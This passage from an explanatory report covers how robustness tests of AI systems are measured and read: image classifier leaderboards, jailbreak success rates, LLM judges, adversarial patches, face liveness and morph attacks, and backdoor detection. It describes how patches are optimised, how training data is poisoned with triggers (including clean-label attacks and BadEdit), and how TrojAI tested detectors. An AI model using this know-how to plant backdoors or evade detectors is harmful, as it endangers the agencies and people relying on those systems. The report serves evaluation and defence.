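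The choice of denominator also changes how the leading image classifiers compare. The next table shows the top model on each leaderboard, and its last column is robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 row for the 8/255 budget comes from RobustBench. The other rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed all 186 robust models on the four leaderboards.

| Data and budget | Accuracy without attack (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Pass rate among initially correct cases (%) |
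|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 78.8 |

The ImageNet model's robust accuracy is more than 11 points below that of the CIFAR-10 model with the 8/255 budget. Among cases they classified correctly before the attack, the two models are level, though the ImageNet attacker had only half the budget. No model on the leaderboards has beaten these scores, and the newest models there date from 2024.

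The lower three scores may be too high. All three are for models that use MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, and were measured with AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its score to 73.10 percent, so RobustBench ranks it second.

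### Combining several attacks

Suppose the agency runs a second attack on the original 1,000 claims. The model gets 600 right under this attack and 510 right under both attacks. The agency could report the average of the two pass rates, (64.0 + 60.0) / 2 = 62.0 percent, or the pass rate under the stronger attack, 60.0 percent. It could also count a claim as a pass only if the model gets it right under both attacks, which gives 51.0 percent. This is the worst-case robust accuracy, and it is the right figure if an attacker can try both methods on each claim. The 60.0 percent figure suits an attacker who must use one method for all their claims.

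AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the cases that the previous ones failed to break, so its result is automatically the worst case across all of them. But it covers only one type of budget at a time, and a model trained against small changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), by an independent researcher, examines this problem as part of a wider criticism of how researchers evaluate robustness. It reviews nine sources and lists eight assumptions that they rely on without proper testing. The two that Talluri ranks as most consequential are that a fixed set of attacks represents safety, and that average robustness is close to the worst case. Against the second, Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with 16 models and nine attacks, in which robustness to the worst attack was below random guessing even when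 averages improved.

Talluri also built a testing tool, Auto-ART, and applied it to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The tool used budgets based on the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, the last of which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Robust accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than the L∞ result alone, and the lowest accuracy for any one norm was 23.5 points lower. An attacker who could choose the norm separately for each picture would reduce accuracy at least as much as the worst single norm did.

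A minimum can't exceed an average, so the direction of this result is expected, but its size is less certain. The size depends on the budget for each norm, and Talluri's L∞ budgets go up to 0.3, nearly ten times the leaderboard's. In the abstract, the gap between average and worst-case robustness is 23.5 points, but in the results section it is 11.2. Three of the ten models also have labels that don't match their leaderboard scores.

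Auto-ART gives two different denominators for its 92 percent figure on detecting gradient masking. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack and make the model look robust. According to the abstract, the tool was right about 92 percent of the configurations it flagged. In the detailed results, 92 percent is the share of 12 known cases of masking that the tool found. A tool that flagged everything would find all 12, so this share doesn't measure false alarms. Talluri also set one of the detection thresholds using 12 known cases, which makes the figure a poor guide to how the tool would perform on new models.

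### How much could chance explain?

Another sample of claims would have given a slightly different pass rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeatedly drew new samples and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a pass rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

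If a model passes 95 of 100 cases, the interval runs from about 88.8 to 97.8 percent. Another model that passes 91 may be just as good. The fraud model passed 640 of 1,000 cases, and its interval is narrower, from 61.0 to 66.9 percent.

A perfect score is also uncertain. A system with a true failure rate of 3 percent has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 independent cases. Passing all 100 therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 percent. (The upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is 3.7 percent.) Lowering the 3 percent limit to 1 percent takes 299 cases without a failure.

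These calculations assume that the testers drew the cases at random from the population they want to describe. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to draw from, and an attacker will look for whatever the test left out. The interval around 64.0 percent covers only other claims of the same kind under the same attack, so a new attack could reduce the rate to 10 percent without contradicting the statistics.

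*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a framework for automated security tests and demonstrates it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. From an earlier study's 560 multi-message attacks, Lempinen and colleagues hand-picked 25 templates that ask for instructions harmful in almost any setting. Even if the sample had been random, 25 passes out of 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of 11 percent. Because the templates were hand-picked, there is no statistical basis for an interval that covers the other attacks.

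### One try or fifty?

Attackers can often try again, as the London gang did with its rejected claims. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. A 2 percent chance per try becomes 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, over 50 tries.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal. Suppose testers try each of 100 forbidden requests 50 times on a chatbot and succeed in 100 of the 5,000 attempts, or 2 percent. If the successes are spread by chance, about 64 of the requests will have worked at least once, but the same rate could come from two requests that work every time and 98 that never do. The 2 percent alone doesn't distinguish these results, so the report should also include the number of tries per case and the share of cases with at least one success.

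A conventional fraud model normally gives the same claim the same score every time, so an attacker has to change something between tries. He can learn from each answer, so his chances may rise faster than the formula predicts. Language models usually vary their answers to the same prompt, so Lempinen and colleagues let testers repeat a test under identical conditions and argue that a single run isn't enough.

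In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Using jailbreaking as their main example, they attribute many of these conclusions to comparisons of unlike things or to measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to. The same chatbot could have an attack success rate of 2 percent per try and 64 percent over 50 tries, so ranking two systems would be meaningless if one were measured per try and the other over 50 tries.

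### When another model marks the test

A program can check a classifier's label against the correct one, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement. Testers often use a second language model for this. The one Lempinen and colleagues use to detect successful jailbreaks is 92 percent accurate.

An error rate of 8 percent can distort a result badly when successful attacks are rare. Assume that the judge is right 92 percent of the time about both successful and failed attacks. If 10 percent of attacks really succeed, it will report

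0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.164

or 16.4 percent. If no attack succeeds, it will still report 8 percent. When half of all attacks succeed, the two kinds of error cancel out and the reported rate is correct. A judge that mostly misses harmful answers would have the opposite effect and make a weak system look safe.

Testers can correct for this if they know both error rates. They subtract the judge's false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divide the result by the difference between the share of real successes the judge detects and its false-alarm rate. In the example, (0.164 − 0.08) / (0.92 − 0.08) gives back 10 percent. To measure both error rates, people need to mark a sample of harmful and harmless answers, because the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough for this correction. The error rates may change when testers use the judge on a new chatbot or a new type of attack.

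### The cost to everyone else

A pass rate needs to be read alongside the accuracy on ordinary inputs and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly stops. Otherwise, a useless system can get a perfect score. A chatbot that refuses every request passes every jailbreak test, and a fraud model that flags every claim catches every disguised fraud.

The invented fraud model flags 30 of its 800 honest claims before any attack, a false-alarm rate of 3.75 percent. A fifth of the test claims were fraudulent, but fraud may be much rarer in real use, which would make more of the flagged claims false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the model would, at the same rates, catch 75 and flag about 371 honest ones, so roughly five out of six flagged claims would be honest.

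Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared robust image classifiers with normally trained ones of the same design. The robust ones were on average 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate on unattacked images, depending on the leaderboard. Comparisons with the best normal model of any design show larger average gaps, up to 29.5 points, but part of the difference comes from the better designs.

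Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often attacks occur. On ImageNet, the robust models average 73.12 percent without an attack and 46.69 percent under one, and normal training would have given them 8.52 points more on ordinary pictures. Assume that a normally trained model gets nothing right under attack, which is what RobustBench lists for one on CIFAR-10. If a share *q* of inputs is under attack, the two kinds of model make equally many mistakes when

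8.52 × (1 − *q*) = 46.69 × *q*

which gives *q* ≈ 0.15. Below that, the robust models make more mistakes overall. An agency that expects attacks on 1 percent of its inputs could still prefer one, but only if a successful attack costs it much more than an ordinary error, about 18 times as much on these figures.

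## How are cameras and face checks attacked and tested?

The attacks behind the RobustBench scores change the pixel values in an image file. Someone walking past a camera can't reach the file and can only change what they wear, carry or hold up. A change of 8/255 in each colour value would be lost when the camera captures the scene, because a passing cloud can change the picture by more.

Attackers therefore make a large, visible change to a small area. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a model err when it appears in the camera's image. The intruder in Sehatbakhsh and colleagues' example uses one. A guard would notice the patch at once, but nobody may be watching until the model raises an alarm.

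### Designing a patch that works from more than one spot

A printed patch loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees. Five metres away, its view is 10 metres across, so a patch 40 centimetres wide fills about 77 pixels. At 20 metres the patch fills about 19, and finer details blur into an average colour. If the intruder turns, the patch looks narrower and slanted. The printer can't produce some of the colours in the design, sunlight and shade shift the printed ones, and the camera adds noise and compresses the image.

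A patch that an attacker optimises on a single photograph usually fails under these changes. He can instead optimise it over many simulated views at once:

minimise, over *p*, the average of *s*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *t*)) over many *x* and *t*

Here *p* is the set of colours in the patch, *x* is a photograph of a person, and *t* is one set of viewing conditions. *A* pastes the patch into the photograph under those conditions, and *s* is the detector's score for "person". In each round, a program draws a batch of photographs and gives the patch a random size, angle, brightness and blur in each. It runs the detector, computes the gradient of the average score with respect to the patch's colours, and adjusts the colours slightly within the range a printer can produce. After many rounds, the attacker prints the patch. To compute the gradient, the attacker needs the detector's parameters or a substitute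 model from which the attack transfers.

Judging patches by their average score across several views, rather than their best score in one, can change which patch ranks first. In an invented test with five views, the detector misses the intruder when its score is below 0.5. One patch gets scores of 0.05, 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65, so it hides the intruder only in the first view, and its average is 0.56. A second patch gets 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.55. Its lowest score is higher than the first patch's, but it hides the intruder in four of the five views and its average is 0.44.

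An agency can't determine from a per-frame success rate alone whether an intruder can cross a yard undetected. If a patch works in 90 percent of frames and the crossing takes 50 frames, the chance that it works in all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, if the frames are independent. But neighbouring frames aren't independent, because they show nearly the same view, and some systems ignore a detection that lasts only one frame. A tester therefore has to specify whether a pass means one frame or one crossing.

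### GARD and its testbed

The best-known government effort to make such tests comparable was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. According to the programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might not be relevant to security. DARPA wanted to develop defences against broad categories of attack and test them in scenarios.

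The programme's researchers, from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research, released their tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The main tool is Armory, a virtual testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario. The tester can then change the scenario and check whether the defence still works. MITRE generated data sets and scenarios for Armory. Armory also includes many attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks.

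APRICOT, a benchmark data set in the same release, covers printed patches used against object detectors. It lets users project objects in three dimensions, which makes a physical attack easier to reproduce. Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies", defences with known faults that developers can practise finding. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, wanted to improve people's skill at evaluating defences as much as the defences themselves. According to DARPA, researchers often believed that a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that minor deviations broke it.

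Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tools were for developers in the military, the rest of government and the private sector, and that a related programme would address the military more specifically (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). Harper (2024) reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* that by March 2024 DARPA was passing on technology from GARD to protect military AI.

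DARPA's two public accounts of GARD describe tools but give no scores for any defence. They show that a developer can get a repeatable test bench, with attacks and data, for free, but not that any military camera system resists an adversarial patch. To find out whether its own cameras do, an agency would have to build a test scenario that resembles its site, and a good score in Armory would cover only the attacks in the library.

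### Three ways to cheat a face check

An attacker has better conditions in a remote face check than in a yard, because he holds the camera, chooses the lighting and can often try again. He typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software checks that the document is genuine, compares the two faces, and looks for signs that the selfie shows a live person. This last step is called liveness detection or presentation attack detection.

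In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something false in front of a camera, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) distinguishes two aims. An impersonator wants the system to accept him as a particular other person, while somebody on a watchlist may only want it not to recognise him. NIST calls the second aim "evasion", but "concealment" is clearer here because both aims involve evasion attacks.

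In a morphing attack, the attacker blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. Suppose a man without a criminal record applies for a passport with a blend of himself and a wanted friend. If the passport office accepts the photograph, it issues a passport that both men can use. Forgery checks won't catch this because the passport is genuine. The attack depends on applicants supplying their own photographs, so an office that takes the photograph itself removes most of the opportunity.

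In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the software. One way to do this is with a virtual camera, a program that the phone or computer treats as a physical camera. Nothing passes through a lens, so a liveness detector has no paper texture or screen edge to find. Injection also removes the obstacles that make patches difficult, because the attacker controls the pixels directly. A change too small to survive printing may therefore work. Ngan and colleagues call injection an important part of the threat, but their evaluation covers only physical attacks.

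### How well do matchers and detectors handle morphs?

NIST runs a continuing evaluation of morphs, described in *FATE MORPH*. One measure applies to face matchers, the programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. NIST sets each matcher's threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people produces a match, then calculates the share of morphs that match both of the people blended into them.

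Over seven years, matchers from five leading developers became much better at recognising genuine users, but their vulnerability to morphs fell little or not at all. Mei Ngan of NIST showed these results in a May 2026 update, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. One plausible reason is that a good matcher has to recognise a person despite ageing, a new haircut and poor light. A morph contains real features of both people, so a matcher that tolerates such differences may tolerate the morph too. Raising the threshold until the matcher rejects morphs would also stop some honest travellers with old passport photographs.

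Agencies can add a separate morph detector. Some detectors examine only the submitted photograph, and others compare it with a second, trusted picture, such as a live capture at the border. NIST measures how often detectors classify morphs as ordinary photographs (the morph miss rate) and how often they classify ordinary photographs as morphs (the false detection rate). The summary table gives the miss rate at a false detection rate of 0.3 percent.

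Even at that strict setting, a detector would raise about 300 false alarms per 100,000 honest applications, and the passport office would have to investigate each one.

*Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) concludes from independent benchmarks that some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in practice. It also covers what staff should do after an alarm. Detectors that score well on older morphs may do worse on new ones. NIST adds new kinds of morph to its tests as techniques appear, and two recent additions use diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators.

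### Two error rates for liveness

Tests of liveness detectors use a pair of rates from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) covers missed attacks, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers genuine users whom the detector wrongly rejects:

APCER = attacks classified as genuine / all attack presentations

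BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations

If a liveness detector misses 15 of 500 attacks and rejects 100 of 2,000 genuine users, its APCER is 3 percent and its BPCER is 5 percent. APCER measures only how often attacks get past the liveness detector. An impostor who passes the detector still has to match the photograph on the document.

Adjusting the threshold to miss fewer attacks also rejects more genuine users, so Ngan and colleagues fix one of these rates at 1 percent and report the other. Fixing the share of genuine users rejected suits an airport gate where fraud is rare and long queues are a problem, while fixing the share of attacks missed suits access to a bank account.

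### NIST's test of 82 detectors

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 prototype detectors from 45 developers in 2023. The detectors were passive, meaning they judged an existing image or video without asking the user to blink or turn. The researchers ran them on stored files that NIST had kept secret, with about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. All the attack types were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them.

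The table shows the best result any detector achieved on still images against each type of impersonation attack. NIST disclosed only the types that several developers could detect well.

| Attack | Images | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine users are rejected (%) | Genuine users rejected when 1% of attacks are missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
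| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13 | 20.0 |

Different detectors led on different rows of the table, and for types 1 and 4 the leader also changed with the threshold. An agency that buys one product therefore gets a worse set of results than the table shows, and an attacker can choose the attack type that product handles worst. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate detectors gave better results than the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack.

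The second row shows that test images can make detectors look more accurate than they are. In the first set, the hands and the edge of the paper or tablet were usually visible. After zooming removed them, error rates rose for all the detectors, in some cases by a lot. Some detectors had probably learned to look for a tablet's frame, which an attacker can keep out of the picture by moving closer.

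Concealment was harder to detect than impersonation. On the same 619 images of type 4, the best of the 27 detectors for that task missed 62 percent of attacks when it rejected 1 percent of genuine users. For flexible silicone masks, the best detector missed 5 percent. An agency that checks people against a watchlist therefore can't rely on a supplier's score for impersonation.

### Live volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility

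Stored images can't show how well people can use an app, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products with volunteers at a facility in Maryland. In 2024, its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration assessed six active and 15 passive liveness products. Active products require the user to do something, such as move their head. About 660 volunteers served as genuine users, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks. DHS grouped the attacks into classes A, B and C, from least to most sophisticated.

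DHS wanted products to miss fewer than 3 percent of attacks and reject fewer than 3 percent of genuine users. It counted a missing answer as an error when the user was genuine but not when the attempt was an attack, so a product that often gave no answer could look inconvenient but secure. In 2025, DHS followed up with the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which allowed products to reject up to 5 percent of genuine users. The counts below come from two articles in the trade publication Biometric Update, *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

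| Test | Products | Within the limit for rejected genuine users | Within the limit for missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, active | 6 | None | Class A: 10 of 12 combinations of product and phone; classes B and C: 6 of 12 |
| 2024, passive | 15 | 9 | 21 of 45 combinations |
| 2025, active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025, passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

The limits changed between the two years, so the table can't show whether products improved, but it does show that a product within one limit often exceeds the other. In 2024, two active and two passive products stopped every attack. Across all the active products, however, between 3.5 and 58.6 percent of genuine users were rejected, depending on the product and phone. Active products failed 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 or over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics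 assessment*. A benefits agency would have to offer many of the people who fail another way to prove who they are, and an attacker could use that route too.

The median product in the 2024 DHS test missed 2 percent of attacks that used screens or printouts, the easiest kind to prepare, and the worst missed 88 percent. DHS had described the products it selected as broadly representative of the state of the art, so an agency can't assume that every product on the market will detect a photograph.

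In 2025, a passive product from Paravision missed 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected under 0.5 percent of genuine users. Only two of the other 11 came close to the limit on missed attacks. Among the active products, Idemia's met every limit, missing 3.3 percent of attacks and rejecting 4.8 percent of genuine users. Another missed no attacks but rejected 6 percent of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit.

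A product that stops the most sophisticated attacks can still miss simpler ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reported on two products that the company Aware entered in 2025. The active product blocked every attack in classes A and B, and the passive one blocked every attack in class C, the most sophisticated class. The passive product still exceeded the overall limit on missed attacks, so it must have let through simpler attacks from class A or B, which a test using only expensive masks would not have revealed.

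The face matcher adds protection, but less against an attacker who chooses a demographically similar victim. In the 2024 demonstration, most matchers rejected random impostors more than 99.99 percent of the time, but impostors who shared the victim's demographic characteristics succeeded ten times as often. In the 2025 rally, 10 of 16 matching products met all minimum requirements and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

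### The same products in a dark room

DHS and its partner laboratory also examined how much the results depend on test conditions. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) collected selfies from 634 volunteers on three phone models and ran nine commercial passive detectors on the images. The suppliers had set their detectors to reject 1 percent of genuine users. Eight of the detectors were already in operational use.

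Seven of the nine products rejected fewer than 3 percent of genuine users on every phone when staff guided volunteers in office light. Four stayed below 3 percent when an app took the picture automatically, without staff, and only one did in near darkness, at 20 lux or less. The researchers used a statistical model of all the results to estimate that a typical product that rejects 1.4 percent of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8 percent with automatic capture and 5.4 percent in low light.

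Some failure rates were much higher than the averages. One product rejected almost no volunteers in office light, but in low light it rejected 66 percent of them on an iPhone 14, 38 percent on a Google Pixel 7 and 4 percent on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another rejected up to 44 percent even in office light, though its supplier had aimed for 1 percent.

Howard and colleagues tested no attacks, so their figures don't show whether darkness also helps an attacker in a mask. It could help indirectly, because an agency whose honest users keep failing in dim rooms will be tempted to loosen the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

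## How are backdoors put into models, and how often are they found?

An attacker who gains access to a model before the agency does can add a weakness, called a backdoor or trojan, and choose the pattern that activates it, called the trigger. A printed patch, by contrast, exploits weaknesses that the model already has.

Suppose a supplier is training a classifier to sort aerial photographs into "vehicle" and "no vehicle" (the example is invented). An attacker takes 200 of the 20,000 training pictures, all of them showing vehicles, pastes a small orange square into each and changes the label to "no vehicle". The supplier notices nothing and trains the model as usual, which means lowering the total loss:

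Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + Σ *L*(*f*(*A*(*x*)), *t*)

The first sum covers the 19,800 untouched pictures with their correct labels *y*. The second covers the poisoned ones, where *A* adds the square and *t* is the attacker's label. The poisoned pictures show vehicles, so early in training the model labels them "vehicle" rather than *t*, and their loss is high. The training program then adjusts the parameters until an orange square outweighs everything else in the picture. This hardly affects the first sum, because the untouched pictures contain no orange squares.

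An ordinary test set contains no pictures with the trigger, which here is a square. If a clean model gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right, the poisoned one will therefore get about 950 right too. The poisoned model could still label 98 percent of vehicle pictures with the square "no vehicle". This share is its attack success rate, and a tester can't measure it without knowing the trigger. The tester can't try every pattern either, because a five-by-five grid of squares in eight colours already allows about 4 × 10²².

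The attacker needs a trigger that rarely turns up by accident, since unexplained errors would make users suspicious. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, gives an example on the page for its backdoor programme, *TrojAI*. A model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could have a backdoor that makes it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

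Somebody who checks the training labels might spot a vehicle labelled "no vehicle", so a clean-label attack leaves every label correct. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes such an attack on models that detect malicious PDF files. The testers gave some harmless training files a particular combination of properties and left them labelled as harmless. A model trained on these files learns to associate the combination with harmlessness, and an attacker can then give a malicious file the same properties.

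### Poisoned data, altered weights and altered architecture

To poison data, an attacker only needs access to part of the training set, because the victim does the training. An attacker who has the finished model can alter its weights (parameters) directly. For example, they can fine-tune the model (train it further) on poisoned examples and upload the result under a name similar to the original's.

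An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It changes one part of a language model so that the trigger produces the attacker's output. On two older models, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, its success rate was often close to 100 percent, and the models' ordinary performance barely fell. A related method uses a topic, such as computer science, as the trigger, so a filter that looks for particular words could miss it.

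An attacker can put a backdoor in a network's architecture, for example by changing the function that computes each neuron's output. TrojAI left these backdoors out because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design. The weights are harder to check because a buyer has no list of correct values to compare them with.

### How many documents does it take?

Language models learn from more web text than anyone can check in full. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to put a backdoor into a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 250 poisoned documents were enough at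 every model size tested. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison.

If each document had 1,000 tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.004 percent of the smallest training set and 0.0001 percent of the largest. An earlier study cited by Reese and colleagues planted a lasting denial-of-service backdoor with 0.001 percent of the training data. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that share would be 2,600 such documents, and the number would grow with the data. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier backdoor also had to survive later safety training.

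The backdoor in the 250-document experiment made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, which could disrupt a public chatbot. This result doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model to leak records or give plausible false advice when triggered. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which an agency or its contractor often supplies.

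### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI is the largest public source of evidence on whether a buyer can find a backdoor in a finished model. IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams built the detectors, and NIST and three other laboratories tested them. In the programme's scenario, an outside supplier had trained the model and the buyer could not observe the training.

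The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the early image rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and used coloured polygons as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, or only in one position or colour. To teach the model this restriction, the testers also put the polygon on other signs and left those labels correct. Other triggers tinted the whole picture. In photographs with several objects, a trigger could make a model miss one zebra but still detect the rest.

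In the text models, the triggers were words or phrases. The reinforcement-learning models, which learn from rewards, steered an agent across a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. The testers rewarded the agent for entering the lava when the trigger was present.

For each round, the testers published some labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on its own machines without network access. Each detector had to return the probability that each secret model contained a backdoor. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have gradually tuned a detector to the secret test set. The testers held back another set of models to check for this.

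The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. A single confident mistake can raise the score a lot. Giving a clean model a 99 percent probability of having a backdoor adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6, to the sum before averaging. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, and the programme later switched to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the image-classification-aug2020 round, one team had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, so its detector ranked models better than chance but made very confident mistakes.

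### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. A program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and largest values, and a separate classifier learns which statistics distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

One kind of backdoor makes an image classifier label any picture containing a trigger as the same class, such as "no vehicle". The classifier's last layer usually has a row of weights for each class. The row for the target class tends to accumulate large positive weights, because features from all the other classes must now lead to it. In a model with ten classes, the weights in that row might add up to 11, while those in each of the other rows add up to between 3 and 5.

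Weight analysis is fast. In most of the rounds with reported times, one team's detector checked the whole set in under an hour. It works best on small models and when many similar models with known labels are available. In a large model, an attacker can spread the change over many weights. Neurons can also appear in any order, so the same position may mean different things in two models trained from scratch. Sorting the weights raised the AUC of one method from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of small digit classifiers. On street-scene classifiers fine-tuned from public models, where the positions already matched, sorting lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80.

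Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class *t* that an attacker might have chosen, a typical version looks for a patch *p* and a mask *m*, which marks where the patch goes:

minimise, over *m* and *p*, the average of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*), *t*) + *λ*·size(*m*)

The loss is low when the model classifies all the patched pictures as class *t*, and the last term, weighted by *λ*, penalises large patches. If nine classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth may be the target of a backdoor.

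Reconstructing a trigger uses almost the same calculation as designing an adversarial patch, so it can also find weaknesses in clean models. In object detection, adversarial patches on clean models can succeed more than half the time, while reconstructed triggers often succeed only 50 to 70 percent of the time, so the two are easy to confuse. The method also struggles with triggers that cover the whole picture, several triggers for one class, and triggers that resemble ordinary data. It takes far more computation than weight analysis. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours for one object-detection model when the limit was ten minutes, and a team led from Purdue University had to narrow the search to meet that limit.

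### Results from the rounds

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method. A dash means that they list none.

| Round | Secret test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-classification-jun2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| object-detection-aug2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| image-classification-sep2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
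| object-detection-feb2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| cyber-network-c2-feb2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

The reinforcement-learning scores in the last column are for a team whose method measures how strongly each part of the agent's view influences its next move, without reconstructing a trigger. In the published example, the clean agent's calculations show a strong influence against entering the lava that is missing from the backdoored agent's.

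The two object-detection rounds suggest that a good score in one test may not carry over to another. The first round used one data set and two model designs, while the second had more variety in both. The best score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 in the first round to 0.75 in the second. The method that had scored 0.96 then scored 0.52, little better than guessing. Neither approach did well on models that detect botnet commands in network traffic.

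The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models. If six had backdoors, finding all six would still be compatible with a true detection rate of about 61 percent. The backdoors were also easy to find, because each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. The trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" appeared so often in fine-tuning that models completed it after the word "mercury". The Purdue team's winning method exploited the fixed responses by trying each token in the vocabulary as a first word and looking for a continuation that the model produced with unusually high probability.

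In a later set of models, the testers made the backdoors less rigid. The trigger caused the model to answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a made-up product, worded differently each time. Reese and colleagues conclude that finding backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation.

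### Do detectors work on models they weren't built for?

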